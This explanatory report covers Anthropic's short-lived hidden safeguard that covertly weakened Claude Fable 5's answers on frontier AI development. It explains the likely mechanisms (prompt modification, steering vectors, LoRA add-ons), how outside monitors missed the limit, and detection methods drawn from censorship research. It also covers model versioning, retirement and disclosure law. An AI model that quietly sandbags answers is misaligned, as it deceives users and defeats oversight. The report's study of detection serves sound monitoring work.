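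At least one person, Stella Laurenzo, did have records of how Claude Code had behaved. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads a file, edits it or runs a program. According to InfoQ (2026), Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, and a change in the tasks people were giving Claude could produce some of the same patterns. But the records came from long, real sessions, which a monitor with a fixed list of short prompts never tests.

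## Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards of June 2026

The Claude Code faults of early 2026 could affect any user, but in June Anthropic introduced a limit that depended on what a person asked about. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. According to one passage, Fable 5 would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, and users would not see when this happened.

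*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage, which Anthropic soon replaced. The passage's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and longest stage of training), the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

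*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a backlash began within hours of the release. Within about two days, Anthropic promised to make the limit visible, though it kept the limit in place. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it told WIRED, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic revised the card on 11 June.

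### How the safeguard weakened answers

A classifier, a filter that sorts requests by subject, screened for requests about frontier AI development. Fable 5 still answered flagged requests, but the system first made a change intended to make the answers less useful. Anthropic gave three examples of methods for doing this but did not say which it used.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general.

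A steering vector changes the model's internal activity. While a model processes text, it represents the text at each stage as a long list of numbers, $h$. Researchers can find another list, $v$, that corresponds to some behaviour, and add it during the calculation:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the addition pushes the model towards the behaviour, or away from it if $\alpha$ is negative.

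The best-known form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning is LoRA, whose small add-on to a large table of weights $W$ is the product of two thin tables:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, about 0.4% of that. A server can therefore keep the add-on in memory and use it only for flagged requests.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the hidden safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguard, so users probably saw fewer obvious symptoms.

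Anthropic's other new safeguards were visible to users. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the app notified the user. The API, by default, refused the request and gave a reason.

### A public policy without notice in use

Anthropic disclosed in the card that Fable 5 sometimes held back on AI development, but not when it did so. Even users who had read the card could not tell whether it had held back on a particular answer.

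The average of 0.03% is also a poor measure of the effect on the people most likely to be affected. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the flagged requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, since companies that develop AI tend to be heavy users.

Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 gives a poor answer 10% of the time normally and 50% of the time under the limit. For an average request, the chance that a poor answer was produced under the limit is 0.15%. For an organisation with 30% of its requests flagged, the chance is 68%. Unlike most users, AI developers had good reason to suspect the safeguard when they got a poor answer, but they had no way to tell which answers to distrust.

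### Why Anthropic hid the limit, and the objections

Anthropic set a limit because it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up work on powerful systems by other developers, who might lack adequate safeguards. The company said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop the developers most willing to break it.

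In a post that Willison quotes, Anthropic gave a different reason for hiding the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the warning disappears, so the safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so release the model quickly with "very few false positives". When it made the limit visible, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

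The argument about probing has some merit, because an attacker who gets no warning has to judge the quality of each answer instead. But hiding the limit also prevented honest users from reporting mistakes, because a researcher whose harmless request set off the classifier would have received a weaker answer with no sign of the cause. Outsiders therefore could not check Anthropic's claim about false positives. The visible version may have turned out fairly precise. In September 2026, Anthropic listed its safeguard for frontier AI development among those with the lowest false-positive rates, although this is the company's own ranking.

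Critics objected to the secrecy and to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told followers that losing access "in an under the table fashion" was appalling, according to Goldman. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so the limit would increase its lead.

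Making the limit visible addressed only the complaint about secrecy. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, argues instead that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, and that its serious mistake was hiding what it was doing.

### Why more repeats would not have helped

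The routing fault that degraded Claude in August 2025 hit requests more or less at random, so anyone could find it by sending enough of them. The Fable 5 limit depended on the subject of the request. If it had worked at random, about 10,000 requests would have given a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Instead, a monitor could have asked about Swedish history a million times without triggering it, even if a question about a pretraining pipeline might have triggered it every time. To find a limit like this, a monitor needs to ask about more subjects, not ask more often about the same ones.

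The main existing methods would have missed these safeguards. The one-letter prompt "x" and the border inputs have nothing to do with AI development. AI Watchman could include a Wikipedia page about chip design, but copying a page takes no expertise, so a model whose answers were being weakened might still copy it perfectly. A weakened answer is also the hardest kind of non-explicit refusal to detect. The model appears to attempt the task, so the refusal rate would have stayed at zero.

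A monitor also had no baseline of unrestricted answers from Fable 5, because the limit was in place from the day the model became available. The hidden version lasted only a few days, shorter than one of AI Watchman's ten-day rounds.

### Throttling, and how researchers measured it in Russia

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* accused Anthropic of "invisibly throttling" rival researchers. In Internet censorship, throttling means slowing a site down instead of blocking it. The site still loads, so users can easily blame a bad connection.

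In March 2021, Russia's media regulator, Roskomnadzor, throttled Twitter to make it remove posts. *Throttling Twitter* (Xue, Ramesh and colleagues, 2021) found that devices on Russian networks checked the unencrypted first message of each connection for Twitter's domain names. If one appeared, the devices discarded any traffic above roughly 130 to 150 kilobits per second. At 140 kilobits per second, a 383-kilobyte image takes about 22 seconds to arrive.

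To show that this was deliberate, the researchers recorded a connection that fetched such an image from Twitter. They replayed the recording between eight vantage points in Russia and a server at their university, so Twitter's servers could not cause any delay. As a control, they replayed it with every byte of the content inverted, which kept the amount of data the same but made Twitter's name unreadable. The original recording triggered throttling at seven of the eight vantage points.

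They then searched for the trigger by putting 100,000 popular domain names into the same recording, one at a time. Only twitter.com and its link-shortening address, t.co, caused a slowdown. Nearly 600 other domains were blocked outright. A public website that compared how quickly images loaded from Twitter and from elsewhere also collected 34,016 measurements showing large slowdowns from 401 Russian networks.

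The large censorship observatories were not equipped to detect this throttling. They focused on blocking and counted a slow page as accessible if it eventually loaded. Remote probing also missed it. Xue and colleagues sent Twitter's name to 1,297 servers inside Russia and saw no throttling, because it applied only to connections that began inside the country. The first reports had come from activists on a forum. Observatories can adapt, however. OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) describes data showing that Russian providers throttled Twitter from 26 February 2022 and had switched to blocking it by 4 March.

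Roskomnadzor, like Anthropic, had announced its policy, but users saw no notice while they waited for a page. Roskomnadzor announced that the slowdown affected only audio, video and graphics, but Xue and colleagues found that it also affected an address that supplied code Twitter needed to work. The first version of the rule matched any domain containing "t.co", so it also slowed reddit.com and microsoft.com. Outsiders noticed that mistake within a day because anyone can time a download. A weakened answer about chip design is much harder to recognise, since the user seldom knows how good it should have been.

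### Evidence that could reveal a hidden limit

The Russian experiment suggests how to look for one. A monitor could give Fable 5 programming tasks on a sensitive subject and control tasks on an ordinary one, and have a program check the results. Some subjects are simply harder, so it should give the same tasks to a reference model such as Opus 4.8. If $F$ and $O$ are the success rates of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on sensitive tasks ($s$) and control tasks ($c$), the monitor calculates

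$$D=(F_s-O_s)-(F_c-O_c)$$

Suppose Fable 5 solves 70% of the control tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 50%, but both solve 50% of the sensitive ones. Then $D$ is −20 points, because Fable 5's 20-point advantage on the control tasks disappears on the sensitive ones. With about 190 tasks of each kind, a monitor would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

That would still not prove there was a hidden limit, because a new model may improve more in some subjects than in others. A closer equivalent to changing the domain name is to keep the task and change its description. The monitor could ask for the same schedule of calculations across 1,000 chips, once for training a language model and once for forecasting the weather. Consistently better answers to the weather version would suggest that the subject triggered the limit. Equally good answers to both would be less informative, since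 the classifier might have recognised the task under either description.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a general version of this method for models that behave better when someone is testing them. The method holds the task fixed and varies one possible trigger at a time, such as the wording, the user's apparent identity or signs of monitoring. It requires only a public API. Ferrara has not yet tested it, and acknowledges that it would miss any trigger not on the list of those to be varied.

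The best control would be the same model without the safeguard. Anthropic has such a model, Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights, but offers it only to a small number of vetted partners. Even with both models, a benchmark may reveal little. In Anthropic's own comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. A safeguard had openly handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, but the gap was small because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at these tasks, with a score of 82.7%. If each model made 445 independent attempts, a gap of that size would arise about one time in nine even between identical models, so without the visible notices an outsider could have attributed it to chance.

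Adding hidden text to a prompt to weaken answers may leave a more direct trace, because APIs usually report how many tokens they received. If a request of 20 tokens is counted as 70, the provider has probably added about 50. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a scan of nine OpenRouter endpoints that detected hidden system prompts on some of them in this way. A provider could avoid detection by leaving its additions out of the count, and this method can't detect steering vectors or weight add-ons because they use no tokens.

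The evidence about Fable 5 came from reading its system card. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the relevant passage. The current version of the card no longer contains it, although Anthropic acknowledges in the change log that an earlier version described the original safeguard. Outsiders who save dated copies of such documents can therefore establish facts that later tests of the model would not reveal.

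### What a monitor can record now

Since the reversal, the limit has been visible in API responses, and Anthropic's API documentation lists "frontier_llm" as a category of refusal. A monitor can record this category but should not rely on the accompanying explanation, because Anthropic warns that the wording may change. Some refusals have no category.

A monitor that counts error codes would still miss these refusals. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the server returns them with code 200, which marks a successful web request. The refusal appears in a separate field that gives the reason the response stopped.

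In Claude Code, flagged requests went automatically to Opus 4.8, and the program recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that independent evaluators had to search the logs to tell the two models' answers apart. An evaluator who saved only the answers would have attributed some of Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

Someone who had saved Fable 5's answers from 9 or 10 June could send the same questions again and see which ones the visible limit now makes it refuse. A refusal would be only weak evidence that the hidden limit had made the earlier answer worse, because Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be narrower than visible ones.

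### Forethought's proposals

Developers have tried to make their models predictable by publishing specifications of how they should behave, such as Anthropic's Claude's Constitution. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, points out that under the Constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". The hidden safeguard plausibly made the product do what Anthropic had trained the model not to do. The public therefore cannot tell how the whole system will behave from a specification for the model alone.

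Forethought is more worried about limits that a company never discloses. The same technique could make a model favour one government, or give worse answers to members of one political party. A company could introduce such a change quickly and apply it to very few people, and governments could pressure it to do so. These cases are hypothetical, but the Fable 5 safeguard shows that the technique is practical.

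The article proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a violation could then reasonably blow the whistle. The article also recommends that companies prominently disclose any conditional interventions, and either apply their model specifications to every deployed system or publish separate "system specs". Forethought admits that such promises offer fairly weak protection, and wants third parties to verify them eventually.

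Anthropic could have argued that its safeguard complied with a pledge against "undisclosed" interventions, because the system card disclosed it. The pledge's requirement for prominence would have ruled out that argument, but users can read a prominent policy and still not know whether an intervention affected a particular answer. To prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 case, the pledge would also have to require a notice each time the intervention applied.

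GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers regularly publish how well their deployed models follow their specifications. Like an outside monitor's tests, the developers' own tests would miss the limit if they never included a request that triggered it. If a system specification listed the triggers, both the company's testers and outsiders would know which requests to include.

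## How providers name, replace and retire models, and what the law makes them disclose

In June 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5's hidden limit with visible refusals but kept the model's API name, claude-fable-5. A monitor that asked about pretraining pipelines before and after the switch could have recorded a weakened answer and then a refusal under the same name. What a monitor can infer from such a difference depends on what the provider has promised to keep fixed, and the large providers make quite different promises.

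### What a name keeps fixed

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and releases new versions under new IDs. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which is the code that picks each token. If customers notice different behaviour under an unchanged ID, Anthropic tells them that an infrastructure update "is the most likely cause". The faults that degraded Claude in August 2025 were also in the infrastructure. Anthropic could make Claude refuse many more questions overnight by changing the classifiers, without breaking its promise.

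A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with the 4.6 generation. In 2025, Anthropic moved its aliases to new snapshots "typically within a week" of a release, so the answers from an alias could change several days after Anthropic announced the new snapshot.

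OpenAI still offers dated snapshots, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, alongside undated aliases, and customers have had trouble working out how the two relate. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, one asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after the snapshot gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 was shut down and, if so, which model it would then point to. OpenAI now lists both with the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026, so a monitor could not extend its series of measurements by switching to the alias.

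Google promises less in its guide to model names, where it writes that stable models "usually don't change" and recommends them for most finished products. But on 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for the stable model gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash was eight weeks old, and Google had advertised an introductory price for it that would last until the end of the year. Programs that used the old names kept working, so a developer who had not read the changelog could have noticed the change only from the answers.

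Some of these redirects cross from one class of model to another, such as from Pro to Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, includes a notice that requests for gemini-2.5-pro go to gemini-3.8-flash from 1 December 2026. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced on 13 October as its most capable model, are due to go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

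Even customers who ask may not learn this. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked whether requests to a retired model would fail or go to a newer one. The reply was that they fail with a 404 ("not found") error unless the customer uses the alias gemini-flash-latest. That contradicts the changelog, which shows that Google had already redirected at least one preview model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in March 2026. A monitor of Gemini therefore can't rely on error messages to detect that a model has been retired.

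DeepSeek rarely uses fixed names. Its *Change Log* lists eleven upgrades behind the name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026, two of them a week apart. Even names with version numbers have been moved to new models. For example, deepseek-v4-flash pointed to a preview model from April 2026, a retrained version from 31 July and a different model, V4.1 Flash, from 10 September. DeepSeek said the July version had the same architecture and size as the preview, with only the post-training redone. Post-training, the stage in which a company adjusts how a finished model responds, is where a provider would most easily change what the model refuses.

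For AI Watchman, Dai and colleagues tracked DeepSeek's API through the summer of 2025. On 21 August, DeepSeek moved both of its API names to the new V3.1 model. Eight days later, the English refusal rate seemed nearly to double in an incomplete round. The round's missing entries explain the jump better than the new model does, but a single line on the graph covers both models, so anyone studying the jump should know about the switch.

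Companies that host open-weight models set their own rules for retiring them. DigitalOcean emails its customers before it retires a model, then answers any request for it with a 404 error. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* warned that requests for OpenAI's two open-weight models would fail after 1 May. Together AI instead redirects some model names to other models, as it did with Mistral-7B. An error is inconvenient but clearly marks the end of a monitor's data series, whereas after a redirect the monitor keeps collecting answers from the wrong model.

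| Provider | Names meant to stay fixed | Names that can move | Notice before retirement | Requests to the old name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots | Undated names | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | Dated IDs, and undated ones from the 4.6 generation | Undated names of earlier models | At least 60 days | Fail |
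| Google | "Stable" names, usually | "Latest" names | At least 2 weeks for previews; 0 to 29 days in recent redirects of stable models | Fail or go to a newer model |
| DeepSeek | None in current use | All | 3 months for deepseek-chat, none in the log for V4 Flash | Stop working or go to a newer model |
| Hosts of open models | The published weights, if served unaltered | Names the host redirects | Varies by host | Fail at DigitalOcean and Snowflake; some redirected at Together AI |

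### What a response reveals about the system behind it

Some providers return partial information about the system behind a model name. OpenAI's system fingerprint represents the "backend configuration that the model runs with", according to documentation quoted in *Seed param and reproducible output do not work*. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, advises developers to use the fingerprint to monitor backend changes.

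The fingerprint returned with a response is not a version number. *AI model fingerprints are not unique* describes an early test in which a developer sent four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo and received one fingerprint three times and another once. A dated snapshot returned the same two fingerprints in the same proportions. Evidently, several configurations can serve one model name at the same time, which fits Ristea and Mavroudis's later finding that no OpenAI name they studied referred to a stable configuration.

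The fingerprint is still worth saving with each answer, because a shift in the mix of configurations can look like a change in the model. Suppose configuration A refuses 2% of a monitor's prompts and configuration B refuses 6%. If A handles three quarters of the requests, the refusal rate is 3%. If A later handles only a quarter, the rate rises to 5%, although neither configuration has changed. Grouping the answers by fingerprint would show that only the mix had changed. A new fingerprint with unchanged answers probably reflects only maintenance.

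Response codes can help distinguish the effects of a filter from those of the model. OpenAI sets the field that records why a response ended to "content_filter" when a filter causes content to be omitted. If the number of these codes rises but the number of refusals written in ordinary sentences does not, the filter is the more likely cause. But only the provider knows whether it sets the code every time, and a filter that rewrites the prompt would leave the ordinary code in place.

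In November 2026 DeepSeek began letting developers turn on a safety check, which reviews both the input and the output and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. A monitor could send each prompt twice, with the check on and off, and attribute the difference to the check. The result may not apply to DeepSeek's app, since the company describes the option as "basic risk control". Turning the check off may not remove all filtering either, because AI Watchman received moderation errors from DeepSeek's API in 2025, before the option existed.

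Monitors are also losing the temperature setting, which some of them depend on. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records its removal from the API version of 21 October 2026. In older API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default. Google deprecated the same setting in July. Chauvin and colleagues' border-input test needs a temperature close to zero, so it will not work as designed on recent Claude models. Other monitors will have to average out the randomness that this setting let them remove.

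### The app follows its own versions

A snapshot suits researchers because it keeps the weights fixed while they vary the prompts. But most people use the app, which the company updates on a different schedule.

A model can stay in the API for most of a year after it leaves ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT's menu on 13 February 2026 but kept them in the API, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement. The API versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. During those eleven months, a series of measurements of GPT-4.1 can show how the API treats abortion or Israel, but no ChatGPT user can select that model. Even before the removal, GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic. The announcement also included a plan to reduce false refusals in ChatGPT. AI Watchman tracks this behaviour,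 but a monitor of the old snapshots could not have observed the change.

DeepSeek's updates show that a change to the API may or may not reach the app. The company changed V4 Flash in the API on 31 July 2026 and stated that the app and website were unaffected. The update of 17 October reached all three on the same day. Someone using API measurements to detect changes in the app would therefore have been wrong to treat a sudden shift as an app change in July, but right to do so in October, and could have distinguished the two cases only by reading the change log.

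The app also adds a system prompt. Anthropic publishes the core prompt for Claude's apps, and a program can compare each new version with the last. Willison, who follows these prompts, noticed a new paragraph about illegal substances in September 2026. Such a change could affect refusals, and a monitor might take weeks to detect it from answers alone.

The published system prompt is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison found that Claude could follow rules for ending a conversation that were not in the published prompt. When he asked where they came from, Claude described further blocks of instructions for memory, web search and other features. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but by Anthropic's own description the published version does not cover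 every chat. An unchanged public prompt is therefore only weak evidence that the instructions have not changed, as xAI's outdated copy of Grok's prompts had already shown. Anthropic's prompt updates do not apply to its API, so a monitor that uses the API to imitate the app has to supply the published prompt itself, without the unpublished instructions.

### Release notes

Providers write release notes mainly for developers who need to keep their software running. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* listed new image models and a way for voice programs to make telephone calls, among other entries. Anthropic's entry for 27 August concerned the headers that its programming libraries send. These notes help a monitor date a new model, but they are less suited to reporting changes in behaviour, such as a chatbot becoming more cautious about vaccines.

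Providers can also narrow their rules for giving notice without much publicity. In July 2026 Google promised to email customers two weeks before it changed the model behind any "latest" name. By October the promise covered only "breaking changes". Google's guide does not define the term, but developers normally use it for changes that make existing programs fail. A model that refuses twice as many questions still returns valid responses, so under the new wording Google could probably switch to it without emailing customers.

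Google's changelog may also omit some of these switches. It lists two for the alias gemini-flash-latest, to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. According to Google's guide, the alias switches with every new release. Google released three newer Flash models between July and September, but the changelog up to mid-October lists no further switch. Either the alias did not switch or Google switched it without adding an entry. A monitor could find out which by querying the alias and the stable models side by side.

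Lists of past retirements can also mislead, because companies revise them. Anthropic's history names Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4 retired on 15 June 2026, more than three months before Sonnet 5.5 came out, so Anthropic must have recommended something else at the time. OpenAI changed its suggested replacement for GPT-5 from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol during the notice period. Anyone who may later need to know what a company told its customers on a certain date should save the page that day. Saved copies of the Fable 5 system card, for example, preserved the passage that Anthropic later removed.

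AI companies seem to be disclosing less overall. Metaxa and Engler point to "meaningful declines" in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score developers on what they make public. It is harder to tell whether companies disclose less about updates in particular, because the total score can fall for other reasons. Three of the 100 indicators in the first edition, in 2023, concerned updates: a protocol for version names, a change log and a deprecation policy. The others covered matters such as training data, labour and computing power.

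### How retirement ends a time series

Internet censorship researchers can test the BBC's website for decades, but an AI model seldom lasts that long. The Claude models that Anthropic retired between June and November 2026 had snapshot dates only 12 to 14 months earlier. AI Watchman will lose both of its original OpenAI models when GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 about a month later. It also had to change the model name it uses for DeepSeek, which planned to discontinue deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner on 24 July.

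Notice periods can be shorter than a provider's policy suggests. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. It gave six months for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without explaining why on its deprecation page. The three-month period is meant for specialised variants, such as models for coding or deep research, and GPT-4.1 doesn't look like one. A monitor should therefore check each model's dates. A program can do this daily by reading OpenAI's optional "shutdown_date" field.

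The useful time to compare an old model with a new one is while both are available. The table shows some recent and planned overlaps. Anthropic's earliest permitted retirement dates fall one year after release, so the starting dates for its models were calculated by subtracting a year. The figure for OpenAI is based on the assumption that GPT-5.1 became available on its snapshot date.

| Old model | Newer model | Both available | Days |
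|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 to 11 December 2026 | 393 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 to 22 January 2027 | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September to 1 December 2026 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September to 30 November 2026 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September to 8 October 2026 | 36 |
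| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November to 15 December 2026 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | 0 |

AI Watchman runs one round a fortnight, so it could test both models about four times in 63 days and twice in 35. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash on the day it released V4.1 Flash, so customers could not compare the two on DeepSeek's own API. An experimental DeepSeek model that could read images lasted only 20 days.

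An overlap matters because it separates the effect of replacing a model from changes that come later. Let $r_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $r_{\text{new}}(t)$ be the two models' refusal rates at time $t$. If a monitor measures the old model at time $t_1$ and the new one at a later time $t_2$, the difference it sees has two parts:

$$r_{\text{new}}(t_2)-r_{\text{old}}(t_1)=\big[r_{\text{new}}(t_1)-r_{\text{old}}(t_1)\big]+\big[r_{\text{new}}(t_2)-r_{\text{new}}(t_1)\big]$$

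Suppose the old model refused 4% of prompts in its last month, and the new model refused 1% at first, during the overlap, and 3% three months after the old model's last month. The new model's refusal rate tripled, but a monitor without measurements from the overlap would miss the increase and record only a drop from 4% to 3%.

During the overlap, a monitor should send each prompt to both models on the same day. Most prompts will get the same treatment from both, and the evidence is in those that do not. Let $b$ be the number that only the old model refuses and $c$ the number that only the new one refuses. If the models are equally likely to refuse, $b$ and $c$ should be similar, and a standard test (McNemar's) measures how far apart they are:

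$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose a monitor sends the same 1,000 prompts to both models. Both refuse 20 of them, the old model alone refuses another 30, and the new model alone refuses another 10. The old model's refusal rate is then 5% and the new model's is 3%. This gives a $z$ of 3.2, and a difference that large would occur by chance in about one in 600 comparisons. If the monitor had sent each model a different random set of prompts, the same rates would have given a $z$ of 2.3, which would occur by chance in about one in 45. The paired results also show which 40 prompts the models treat differently, as well as the net difference of 20 refusals.

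The old model can also act as a control for filters. If both models start refusing the same pages in the same week, the cause is more likely to be a change in something they share, such as a classifier or the monitor's own code, than separate changes to each model's weights.

If a model and its successor were never available at the same time, researchers can compare them indirectly through an intermediate model that overlapped with both. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 never overlapped, but Sonnet 4.6 was available alongside Sonnet 4 for 118 days and is still available alongside Sonnet 5.5. Each comparison adds error. If the two direct comparisons each have a standard error of 1 percentage point and their errors are independent, the indirect comparison has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Any drift in how Anthropic serves Sonnet 4.6 between the two comparisons would add to that.

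### Access after retirement

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again, but has set no date. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date. Its page gives no price, and customers have to contact the sales team, so this option is more realistic for a business than for a small research group.

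Another platform may keep a model for longer. Anthropic's retirement dates do not apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the version of Claude that Google manages, because Amazon and Google set their own. A customer in the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* noted that Google listed a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for that model on its business platform and none on its developer API. A monitor that moves to another platform measures a model of the same name from a different vantage point, and the new platform may route or filter requests differently. The monitor should measure on both platforms for a while before the move, for the same reason that it should measure two models together.

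Researchers who start late can lose access to a model before it is retired. On 18 September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, to preserve capacity. A research group new to the models could therefore not record a first baseline in late September. Google wrote that the models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". It gave that notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 days after the restriction, and the redirects began on 1 December.

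Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. A researcher who downloads the weights can run the same model on the same software indefinitely, so these models are the best long-term control available. If a model kept fixed in this way suddenly appears to refuse more often, the fault must be in the measuring system. However, open-weight models cannot show how a company's current service behaves.

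### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Most of the practices described so far are voluntary. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed some duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. For models already on the market by that date, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 before then.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and to give it to regulators on request. They must also maintain information for companies that build products on the model, including its intended tasks and the acceptable-use policy. The public is entitled to much less, chiefly a summary of the training content. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as the same model after its provider trains it further, so an update that changes which requests the model refuses would not by itself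 count as a new model.

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signatories agree to revise a model's documentation when the information in it changes, including when they update the model, and to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. Outside monitors could use that archive to answer many of their questions, but it is mainly for regulators. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation but does not require it.

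A change in refusals would trigger these duties only indirectly. If a provider forbade a new category of use, it would have to update the acceptable-use policy in its documentation for business customers. But that documentation could remain accurate if the provider made a classifier stricter without changing the policy, even though users received many more refusals.

The rules are stricter for the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Under the code, their developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and must update it if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The code singles out the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could well have to update its report if a model stopped refusing requests about nerve agents, but almost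 certainly not if it started refusing questions about abortion. Any update would go to the AI Office, and the public would see a summary at most.

### Duties under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use.

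Whether a company must report a change depends largely on whether it counts as a substantial modification, which the law does not define. Editing the system prompt or tightening a filter does not change the model itself, so a company could reasonably conclude that neither requires a report. Retraining a model to refuse more often is more likely to count. Even then, a company might satisfy the law by restating its usage policy, because the report does not have to state how often the model refuses or how its answers differ from those of the previous version.

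The law's other duties concern catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. A company whose framework promised to block certain requests about biological weapons would probably have to disclose a change to that policy. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, but they need not tell the public.

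The two laws would have revealed little about the cases of 2025 and 2026. SB 53 and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only after OpenAI had made GPT-4o more flattering and xAI's old instructions had returned to Grok. Even if the Grok incident happened now, SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the incident involved no new version of the model. Claude Fable 5 was a new model, and if it exceeds the computing threshold, Anthropic had to publish the model's general restrictions on use at launch. The system card's passage about frontier AI development arguably did that. Neither law clearly required Anthropic to tell users when the limit had weakened an answer.

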